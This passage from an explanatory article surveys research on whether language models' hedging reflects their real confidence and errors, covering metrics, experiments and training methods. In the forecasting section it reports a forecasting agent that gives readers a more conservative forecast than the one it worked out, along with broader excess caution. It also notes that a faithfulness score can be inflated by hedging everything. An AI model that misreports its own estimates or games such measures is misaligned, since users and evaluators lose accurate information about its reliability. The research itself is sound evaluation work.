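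The unprompted hedges in the study by Sadi and colleagues scored 0.56, well below that range. Discarding every hedged answer would have removed 25% of the errors and 11% of the right answers. In the simulation, losing the same share of right answers would remove roughly 36% of the errors, and the developer could raise the threshold to remove more. A user who relies on hedges can't filter out more errors, because nearly all the remaining answers are worded in much the same way.

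This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Many of the questions that Sadi and colleagues used lacked a key detail, and some came from a test designed to make models give wrong answers.

### Comparing signals on the same questions

A fairer comparison uses the same questions for every signal. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested four:

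- the model's wording when it simply answers the question;
- its wording when the prompt tells it to hedge if unsure;
- a confidence score that the prompt asks for;
- the agreement among repeated replies.

They converted hedges into numbers with a small model trained on people's ratings of such phrases. These are some of their AUROC results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

| Model | Unprompted wording | Told to hedge if unsure | Asked for a number | Repeated replies |
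|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

All of these models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. In three of the five, unprompted wording separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. For at least two of those three, another signal did so fairly well, so the information was available but the model's ordinary wording didn't convey it. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.62 to 0.82 when prompted to hedge, while GPT-5 barely changed. The signal that would work best for one model couldn't be predicted from another model's result.

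GPT-5 mini's AUROC of 0.76 may overstate how well it hedges. The researchers counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, whereas Sadi and colleagues left such replies out. A model that often declines to answer questions it would have got wrong can therefore get a high AUROC here without hedging well. On another set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini's unprompted wording scored only 0.54.

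Later proprietary models did no better in a specialised field. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) put 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and had another model mark their free-text answers. For every model, hedging predicted wrong answers about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50).

The questions varied widely in difficulty. The three proprietary models got more than 90% right on one topic in basic MRI physics, while every model got less than 30% right on how to operate one manufacturer's scanners. Hedging more on the scanner questions would have been enough for a model to score well above 0.50. These models apparently didn't do that, so a technician couldn't have told from the wording that most of the scanner advice was wrong.

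### When hedging came out best

One large study seems to contradict all this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It compared three signals that need only one reply: the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a confidence score it wrote, and its hedging language. Hedging language did best on average, by about 10%, on both calibration and discrimination.

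But an ordinary user wouldn't see these hedges, because they came from a prompt that told the models to reason step by step and to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". The prompt also asked for a numerical score in the same reply, so every model had to consider its confidence before finishing the reply. Another model then read the reply, with the score removed, and rated how certain it sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. This scale can separate answers more finely than noting only whether each one contains a hedge.

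The rating may also have reflected muddled writing as well as hedging. The smallest models often failed to follow the instructions, and the rating model tended to treat their muddled replies as uncertain. Since many of those replies were also wrong, this raised the AUROC. Qwen3-0.6B, which got only a quarter of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.705 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers also dropped an average of 17% of replies because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence rating.

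All three signals also worked better on subjects such as mathematics and physics than on law and history, where answers depend more on recalled facts. It is harder to predict wrong answers from unprompted hedges on factual questions, as in the studies by Sadi and colleagues and by Radau.

The ranking of the signals also depends on how researchers measure them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared calibration on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The model's own probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated replies and hedging language, and then written scores. One likely reason the order differs from the 80-model study is that this study used only the probability of the chosen option (A, B, C or D), while the 80-model study averaged over every word of the reply, including the explanation. Hedging language did better than written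 scores in both studies.

A signal can reflect a model's uncertainty and still be a poor basis for hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on a task in which they worked with a human partner to place pieces and could ask a question instead of acting. The models were asked for their beliefs, and the study measured how widely these were spread over the possibilities. Models asked more questions when the spread was wide, so it reflected something about their uncertainty. But the spread predicted wrong placements poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Hedging whenever the spread was above its median would have flagged 57–68% of wrong placements, but also 41–48% of correct ones.

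### Hedges that are too cautious

A model can hedge more often on wrong answers than on right ones and still sound far too unsure. Suppose 1,000 answers include 28 wrong ones, and "I could be mistaken" appears on 12 of the wrong answers and 188 of the right ones. The likelihood ratio is again about 2.2, but 94% of the answers with this hedge are right, so a reader who takes it as a sign of serious doubt will distrust many correct answers. The likelihood ratio doesn't show this, so an evaluator should also report the error rate among hedged answers.

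Forecasting is a good place to look for excess caution because forecasters give probabilities that can later be checked against events. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tested several models on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the weakest forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and found significant errors of reasoning in 24. One type of error was to work out a very good forecast and then give the reader a more conservative one. Because the review covered only weak forecasts, it doesn't show how common this error is in forecasts generally.

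*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with those of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For events that did happen, most models usually gave a lower probability than the market did, even though they had seen the market's prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain probability, even when the market did. Some of this gap may be due to ignorance rather than excessive caution, since any forecaster who knows less than the market will tend to give lower probabilities to events that later happen.

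Excess caution is easier to repair than a lack of discrimination. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that uses a formula to move high probabilities closer to 1 and low ones closer to 0. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can improve calibration without changing the AUROC.

No formula can fix forecasts that contain no information about the particular case. Of four agents tested in one study, the one running Grok 4.20 had the best calibration and the worst accuracy. Its forecasts stayed too close to the average to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Liptay and colleagues, who ran the study, compare this agent to a meteorologist who never looks at a radar and gives London's average chance of rain every day. The model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer has much the same problem.

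### Small samples, mixed difficulty and misplaced hedges

A small test will contain few hedged answers. In the table from Sadi and colleagues, 17% of answers were hedged. At that rate, 120 answers would include about 20 hedged ones. If 12 of those 20 were wrong, the error rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. That interval is too wide to show whether hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest.

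With 128 wrong out of 200, the interval narrows to between 57% and 70%. It should be somewhat wider, because the same 142 questions recur across five models and two forms, which means the answers aren't independent.

Mixed difficulty can make a hedge look informative about individual answers when it only marks a hard topic. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 10 wrong, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 60 wrong. It hedges 10 of the easy answers and 50 of the hard ones, choosing them at random within each group:

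| | Hedged answers | Wrong among them | Unhedged answers | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Hard questions | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All questions | 60 | 31 (52%) | 140 | 39 (28%) |

Hedged answers are wrong nearly twice as often as unhedged ones overall, but equally often when easy and hard topics are looked at separately. A newcomer who can't tell easy topics from hard ones would still learn something from the hedges, but an expert who already knows which topics are hard would not. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers within each topic or level of difficulty.

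Sadi and colleagues' questions also varied widely in difficulty. When the questions were complete, the models got 18.4% of one set of trivia questions wrong, but 91.8% of a small group that referred to answer options they couldn't see. The researchers therefore adjusted statistically for differences between questions and between models. The odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high on wrong answers as on right ones, compared with about 2.6 times in the raw table. Mixed difficulty seems to explain little of their result.

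Pooling results from several models can also hide differences between them. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged only 17.5%, so someone who uses one of these models needs the table for that model.

A hedge can also apply to a claim that isn't being marked, in which case the evaluator shouldn't count it. Suppose the answer key contains only the year a footbridge opened, and the model replies, "It opened in 1974, and the county engineer probably designed it." The hedge applies only to the designer. If the evaluator codes the whole answer as hedged, a confident, correct date goes into the hedged row, which makes the hedges look less informative than they are.

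Liu and Cohan reduced this problem by splitting replies into sentences and having a model pick out the hedge in each. When they checked it against 300 samples they had labelled by hand, the model had found every hedge, and 97% of the phrases it picked out were hedges. But the reply about the footbridge makes two claims in one sentence, so the evaluator would also have to separate the claims. For long answers, this means marking each claim separately and giving it its own entry in the table.

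## Testing whether the hedge disappears when the model is confident

To run the absence test, an evaluator measures how confident the model is in each claim and checks whether it hedges the claims it is confident about. She doesn't need an answer key, so she can test a model on the history of a small town even if nobody has compiled the right answers.

However, a model's hedges can match its confidence and still miss its mistakes. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions repeatedly. It gives the same answer every time to 70 of them, and 14 of those answers are wrong. Its answers to the other 30 vary, and it gets 18 of those questions wrong. If it hedges on exactly those 30, its hedging matches its confidence perfectly but misses 14 of the 32 errors. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" in their 2026 paper.

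The opposite can happen too. A model might hedge every answer about an obscure person, even the answers it gives the same way every time. If it is often wrong about obscure people, these hedges will do well on the error test but badly on the absence test.

### Measuring confidence by asking again

To measure a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim, an evaluator asks the same question several times and subtracts from one the share of replies that contradict the claim. An answer that makes several claims needs a separate figure for each. She should leave the model's random variation on when she repeats the question, or every reply may be the same.

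Suppose a model writes, "The clock tower dates from 1887, and the architect was probably John Hale." (The tower and Hale are invented.) Ten new replies might give these results:

| Claim | What the ten replies contain | Contradictions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 1887 | 1887 (five), "the 1880s" (one), 1889 (two), 1891 (two) | 4 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 |
| Designed by Hale | Hale (eight), no architect named (two) | 0 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 |

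The model has hedged the wrong claim. It never wavers about the architect, but it states a shaky date flatly.

Researchers differ on how to count replies that leave a claim open. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts each one as half a contradiction, which would lower the confidence in Hale to 0.9.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate for a single claim. With six out of ten compatible, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83, and with 12 out of 20 it still runs from 0.39 to 0.78. It is safer to compare groups of claims. An evaluator could collect 50 claims with a confidence of at least 0.9 and 50 with a confidence below 0.6, and count the hedges in each group. Three invented models show what she might find:

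| Model | Hedged, out of 50 confident claims | Hedged, out of 50 unsure claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges selectively | 3 | 38 |
| Hedges nearly everything | 41 | 44 |
| Hardly ever hedges | 1 | 2 |

Only the model that hedges nearly everything fails the absence test. The model that hardly ever hedges passes even though it gives readers no warnings, so the evaluator should report both columns.

### A score for faithful hedging

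Counting hedges treats "almost certainly" and "possibly" alike. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score that takes their strength into account. They rate how decisive a claim sounds by the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. The faithfulness of an answer is then

1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its claims.

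Suppose readers take a flat statement as 1.0 and "probably" as 0.7. In the clock tower answer, the gap is 0.4 for the date and 0.3 for the architect. The average gap is 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. If the model had moved "probably" from Hale's name to the date, the gaps would have been 0 for the architect and 0.1 for the date, and the score would have been 0.95 with the same number of hedges.

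The researchers sort answers into ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight, because a plain average over many answers would overrate a model that never hedges but happens to get easy questions. With equal weighting, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, since the gap between its wording and its confidence ranges evenly from 0, for claims it always repeats, to 1, for claims it never repeats. They treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence.

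This score works for a model that never hedges, but it is too high for one that always does. If a model says "possibly" every time, and readers take that as 0.5, the gap between its wording and its confidence averages only 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Yet its wording is as unrelated to its confidence as that of a model that never hedges. A model can therefore score well above 0.5 by hedging more, without placing its hedges any better. An evaluator should also check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

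Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions, drawing 20 extra answers to each question. Without special instructions, the models expressed no uncertainty, even where their answers conflicted, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told Gemini Ultra to hedge if unsure, it scored 0.70 on questions about little-known people and works, but 0.59 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence.

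They also tried telling the models to give less specific answers when unsure, and the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. The score isn't suited to judging that strategy. A model that gives a decade instead of a year becomes more confident in its answer, but this doesn't improve its score because the bands are weighted equally.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. When the models weren't asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues also compared average decisiveness with average confidence across question sets and prompts, and found a statistically reliable positive relation in only two of the 16 models.

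Converting words into numbers is a weak point in this research. Tao and colleagues object that the 2024 study checked its conversion against human ratings of only 18 phrases. When Liu and colleagues applied that study's method to short answers with added hedges, the results correlated with people's ratings at only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their own revised method. This makes small differences between prompts hard to trust, but it hardly affects the finding about unprompted answers, because those contained no hedges to misjudge.

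### Whether different hedges mean different things

A model might use "perhaps" even when it is quite confident. A reader who knew this could adjust for it if the model used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this kind of consistency, without assuming that the models used hedges as people do.

A hedge's marker internal confidence is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, within one set of questions. If "I think" appears in four sentences and the model's confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.75. The lack of a hedge also counts as a marker, so it has its own average.

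They found that average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. They measured the spread as the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean, and it ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a model whose hedges averaged 0.70, a spread of 0.20 would put most of them roughly between 0.56 and 0.84. Confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the models' choice of hedge conveyed little of that variation.

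Liu and Cohan then asked whether the hedges at least kept the same order across sets of questions. They ranked the markers by confidence in each set and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86, but this fell to 0.39 when they left out "no hedge".

An invented example shows why one marker matters so much:

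| Marker | Average confidence in history | Average confidence in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Likely" | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "I think" | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| "Possibly" | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The correlation between the two subjects' rankings is 0.4 with all four markers. It falls to −0.5 without "no hedge", because "possibly" moves from last to first among the remaining three. Unhedged answers ranked first in both subjects, so including them raised the correlation even though the other markers were ordered differently.

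Most models showed a marked drop of this kind. For Qwen3-32B the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, though for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B it stayed at about 0.78. For most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but much less from which hedge it uses. This moderately supports the absence test, since unhedged answers tended to be the confident ones. But the models were instructed to hedge when uncertain, and ordinary users' prompts usually don't include such an instruction.

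In plots for two of the models, the poorest matches between wording and confidence mostly involved hedges with a high average confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may add these hedges automatically, whatever their confidence, and reserve hedges with a lower average confidence for real doubt.

### Changing only the tone of the request

A user who can't sample hundreds of replies can instead ask the same question in two fresh conversations, once politely and once brusquely. Her tone carries no information about when the bridge opened, so it shouldn't affect how strongly the model hedges the date. If the hedge appears with one tone but not the other, it can't be a faithful report of the model's confidence.

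*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment by a high-school student on the forum LessWrong, tried something close to this. It used 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question went to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions, making 900 answers. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o mini scored the hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive), with these average results:

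| Questions | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The drop on opinion questions is very large, but the prompts that changed the tone also told the models whether to include qualifiers, so a model that simply followed instructions would produce the same pattern. For example, when asked for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then added that it had removed the qualifiers on request and that the result was misleading.

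The experiment also provides little evidence about hedges on facts. Most of its factual questions were so easy that the models barely hedged unless invited to, and its data don't show whether the answers were right. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance could affect individual comparisons. A person who rescored 100 of the answers matched GPT-4o mini's score on 67 and came within one point on 92.

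A better test would use difficult factual questions on which the evaluator has already measured the model's confidence. It would vary only the politeness of the prompt, leave out any mention of caveats, and repeat each wording about ten times. The purpose of the question should also stay the same, because an answer meant for an engraved plaque can reasonably be hedged differently from one meant for a pub quiz.

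### Prompting and training for faithful hedging

Methods for aligning a model's confidence with its accuracy can make its hedging less faithful. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tried one such method, which has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. On one set of questions, the method lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21.

The paper's own approach, metacognitive prompting, tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedged wording. This raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction, and by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with the examples but no mention of self-awareness, and 0.75 with both. In all four models tested this way, the examples alone accounted for more than half of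 the gain.

A model that said "possibly" every time would also score 0.75, so these gains might come partly from hedging more. Liu and Cohan give some reason to suspect this. When they gave four models a metacognitive prompt, the confidence behind different hedges became more similar in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and compared hedging and confidence at each step. They found that prompts that had helped other models largely failed on these, and that training a model to reason didn't by itself make its hedging more faithful.

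Changing the model itself has worked better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. Draw ten answers from the model to each of several thousand questions.
2. Estimate its confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradict it.
3. Add a hedge from a fixed list. An answer with confidence between 0.4 and 0.55 gets "possible", for instance, and one between 0.7 and 0.8 gets "quite likely".
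4. Train the model on its own answers with the hedges added.

The training data contain no labels for whether an answer is right or wrong. On the questions about little-known people and works, OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while the original model scored 0.58 when asked to hedge. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

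Some of the answers are strange. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. On the main test set, about 54% of the model's hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible", because the list assigns those words to confidence of 0.2 or less. But a name that turns up in one reply out of ten is a poor guess that could still be right. "I don't know, but one guess is Elsley" would express the same uncertainty more naturally. The list is easy to change, and the researchers got a score of 0.80 with a different one.

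In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on other models and saw smaller gains. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.60 to 0.66 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.67, but Qwen's accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%. They got better results with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. The model adds a confidence score to every sentence and gets a reward when the scores match the agreement among its sampled answers. It gets separate rewards for being right and for confidence that fits accuracy. Training gives extra weight to answers with above-average faithfulness if the model also judged correctly how faithful its scores were. Another model then turns the scores into hedges.

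The final answers scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both now superseded, scored 0.61 and 0.70 with metacognitive prompts. Qwen's confidence scores reached only 0.51 without the extra weight for self-judgement, compared with 0.83 with it. The researchers used a revised measure that covers only the range of confidence each model shows, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones. They also plotted expressed against intrinsic confidence for one set of questions, and the improvement held at every level of confidence, which constant hedging couldn't produce.

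Training also has a practical advantage, because the developer does most of the sampling only once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's hedges after it has answered. Its most robust confidence signal requires several extra replies for each question, so it takes a lot of compute to run.

### Outdated labels and imitation doubt

In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the developer writes the hedges into the training data, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. Suppose the model gives conflicting dates for the clock tower, and the developer labels 1887 as "possible". If a later update adds a good local history to the training data, all ten replies may give 1887, but the old example still trains the model to say "possible". Yona and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox, because a model needs examples to learn how to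 hedge, but fixed examples can train it to express doubt or confidence it doesn't have.

Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because it can estimate confidence from the model's answers during training. But later changes to the model can still make its hedging out of date, so the developer has to rerun the test after each update.

A model can also learn to express doubt without drawing on its own confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. Because models tend to be less sure of rare things, this shortcut would score well on many test sets.

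An evaluator can test whether a model hedges because it is uncertain or because a name is rare by collecting obscure names on which all ten of its replies agree and famous names on which they conflict. A faithful model would hedge on the famous names, while a model that relies on rarity as a shortcut would hedge on the obscure ones. The models trained by reinforcement learning also scored well on mathematics after training only on questions about little-known people and works. That counts against a shortcut based on rare names, though a more general one, such as hedging on whatever looks difficult, could still explain some of the success.

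### Whether faithful hedging is easier than catching errors

Yona and colleagues argue that developers can achieve faithful hedging even if no model can detect all its own errors:

1. To mark every error, a model would have to separate true answers from false ones, and the information needed for that may be missing from the model.
2. To hedge faithfully, it only has to report whether it would tend to give a conflicting answer if asked again.
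3. That depends entirely on the model, so the information must be there.
4. Developers can therefore train for it, without an answer key for the whole world.

The third step needs more support, because information can be present in a model without being available when it writes an answer. Sampling extracts this information by running the model many times, but the model has to hedge within a single reply. Eikema and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible. They trained a version of OLMo2 13B to use its internal state after one question and answer to predict, as a number, how much its answers agree, and it scored 0.81. The reinforcement learning results also support this.

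It is less clear what a hedge should match. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in three ways: from the model's internal states, from its next-word probabilities, and by repeated sampling. On difficult mathematics problems, the averages for one DeepSeek model were 0.76, 0.91 and 0.73, so a hedge that closely matched one estimate would miss another. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that the later stages of training make models more overconfident, so a hedge could accurately reflect a confidence that training has distorted.

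A developer could also game this test by training a model to give the same answer to a question every time, right or wrong, and never hedge. The model would pass because its replies would never contradict each other and its flat statements would all match its confidence. The error test would immediately reveal the problem.

Some researchers reject the first step because they think models contain an internal representation of truth that better tools will eventually find. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation exists for the vast number of obscure facts. If the optimists are right, developers could aim for hedges that catch more errors, including some that the model makes consistently. Faithful hedging would still be worth having in the meantime, but how much it helps depends on the model. It flagged 18 of the 32 errors in the example of 100 questions, but it would flag few if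 nearly all of a model's mistakes were consistent.

### The case for and against standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer appears no matter how confident the model is, so it fails the absence test by design. It can still inform someone who doesn't know how often the model is wrong.

Suppose a newcomer assumes that a chatbot gets about 2% of its answers on local history wrong, and the true figure is 10%. When she first reads the notice "About one in ten of my answers on local history is wrong", she correctly raises her estimate to 10%. When she reads it again under the fortieth answer, she learns nothing, because she already puts the risk at 10%.

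Under Bayes' rule, a disclaimer that appears on every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. It can only correct a reader's mistaken idea of how often the model is wrong overall.

"I can make mistakes" is a much weaker notice, because it gives no error rate and most respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already believed this. It might still inform the minority who didn't.

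There are better arguments for repeating a disclaimer. People forget it, and they pass answers on to others who never saw it. A user may also move to a subject where the model is less reliable. Someone who has used it for recipes may not know how often it gets drug doses wrong, so a notice with her first question about doses would tell her something new.

These arguments support a disclaimer for a new reader or a new subject, but not the same sentence under every answer. Readers who keep seeing the same disclaimer also learn to skip caveats, including the ones that matter. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the general notice outside the answer and using caveats inside it only for doubts about particular claims. The developer can take the notice's error rate from the table an evaluator builds for the error test, and should update it whenever the model changes.

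## Checking whether the answer says where its doubt comes from

Two answers can be equally likely to be wrong and still call for different responses. In examples from Yona and colleagues, one model replies "It depends on what you meant by X" and another replies "I do not recall X". The user can resolve the first doubt by explaining what she meant, but she needs another source for the second, because rephrasing the question won't help. "60% sure" fails the source test because it fits both cases, so she can't tell from it what to do next.

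People seem to want to know where an answer's doubt comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites recent fact-checking research in which people judged explanations of a model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a number alone.

### Six sources of doubt

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or in the world, so a better-informed model would still have it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model hasn't learned. This division is too coarse for a reader deciding what to do, because an ambiguous question and an undecided election both involve aleatoric uncertainty, but the reader can clear up only the question.

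A longer working list, with invented specimens, is more useful to her:

| Source of doubt | Specimen sentence | Reader's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "Do you mean the footbridge or the road bridge?" | Say which |
| Missing facts about the user's case | "The dose depends on your daughter's weight, which you haven't mentioned." | Supply the weight |
| Gap in the model's knowledge | "I don't know who designed it, and John Hale is only a guess." | Look it up |
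| Conflicting evidence | "The council's minutes give 1974, but a newspaper report gives 1975." | Work out which source was better placed to know |
| Limited ability | "I have all the figures, but I often slip in calculations this long." | Redo the calculation in a spreadsheet |
| An outcome nobody can yet know | "The council won't vote on closing the bridge until March." | Wait, or plan for both results |

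The list combines several schemes. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on uncertainty that comes from ambiguous questions, missing documents and the model's limited ability. It sets aside questions that nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicting evidence as a separate source of uncertainty.

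Missing facts about the user's case are easy to confuse with ambiguity, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why they are harder to notice. The wording of an ambiguous question allows more than one reading. "How much of this medicine can I give my daughter?" has only one reading, but it leaves out the daughter's weight. A model can assume a typical weight without saying so and give a confident answer, and the parent may not realise that the weight mattered.

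A doubt can also have more than one source. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked the model Gemma 3 27B to name Walter Matthau's first movie. It consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the answer key listed *The Kentuckian*. The model may have lacked the knowledge, but the question was also ambiguous, because "first" could mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen.

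### Clarifying the question to see whether the answers converge

Repeating a question, as in the absence test, shows how unsure a model is but not why. It can also miss ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly picked one reading of an ambiguous question and answered with apparent confidence. If a model always takes "the bridge" to mean the footbridge, its replies may all agree even when the user meant the road bridge.

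Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, get round this by changing the question:

1. A model writes several clarified versions of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might specify the United States.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. The researchers compare the disagreement among all the answers with the disagreement that remains within each version.

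They measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 bits when all the answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two. In general, each answer's share *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*). The total then divides into two parts:

entropy of all answers = part due to ambiguity + average entropy within the clarified versions

Suppose a user asks when the library opened, in an invented town that has an old library and a new one. Ten answers to each clarified question might give these results:

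| Question | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When did the new library open? | 2003 (ten) | 0 bits |
| When did the old library open? | 1911 (five), 1913 (five) | 1 bit |
| Both sets together | 2003 (ten), 1911 (five), 1913 (five) | 1.5 bits |

The average uncertainty within the two clarified versions is 0.5 bits, so ambiguity accounts for the other 1.0. The 0.5 bits come entirely from the old library, where the model's answers are divided between two dates. A good answer would show both sources of doubt: "The new library opened in 2003. If you mean the old one, it was 1911 or 1913, but I don't know which."

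Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, some of them ambiguous. The part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72, while the other methods they compared scored 0.55 or lower. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when they used the clarifications supplied with the data set instead of a model's own, so much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the right interpretations.

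Which interpretations of a question matter depends partly on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows both should ask which film the user means, but if it knows only the 2016 film, it has no other answer to offer.

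To find out which answers a model has available, the researchers ask it several times to list every plausible one. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead only to that answer. The researchers then ask it the new question repeatedly and keep the answer only if the model reliably gives it. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several do, it should ask for clarification. Describing this rule in a prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify, answer or decline. Applying the rule to the remaining answers worked best overall.

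Even if a model has information about only one film, its answer should identify that film. "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" is four words longer than her name alone, and it lets a user who meant the 1967 film see that the answer is about a different one.

### Separating ambiguity, missing knowledge and chance

Taparia and colleagues look for three sources: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which is the element of chance in how a model picks its words. They vary one thing at a time and measure how widely the answers spread:

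- For input ambiguity, they ask the question in five paraphrases.
- For knowledge gaps, they ask five copies of the model, each with slightly different extra training.
- For decoding randomness, they ask the same model the same question five times, letting chance affect its choice of words.

One of their questions is who voiced Gomez in a cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. Gemma 3 27B always gave the right answer, John Astin, when it picked the most likely next word each time, but it sometimes said Ted Cassidy when its word choice was partly random. A developer could fix that error by changing the settings, without teaching the model anything new.

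The method is better at predicting errors than at identifying their source. On trivia questions, the spread across paraphrases predicted Gemma's errors with an AUROC of 0.76, and the spread across repeated answers did so with 0.64. The knowledge-gap measure scored 0.50, no better than chance, although missing knowledge is an obvious cause of wrong trivia answers. The five copies came from the same model and had little extra training, so they probably shared most of its gaps.

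The paraphrase measure can miss ambiguity in a question. A good paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous as the original, so the model may answer all five under the same interpretation. Even if its answers vary, the reason may be that its ability to retrieve the fact depends on how the question is worded.

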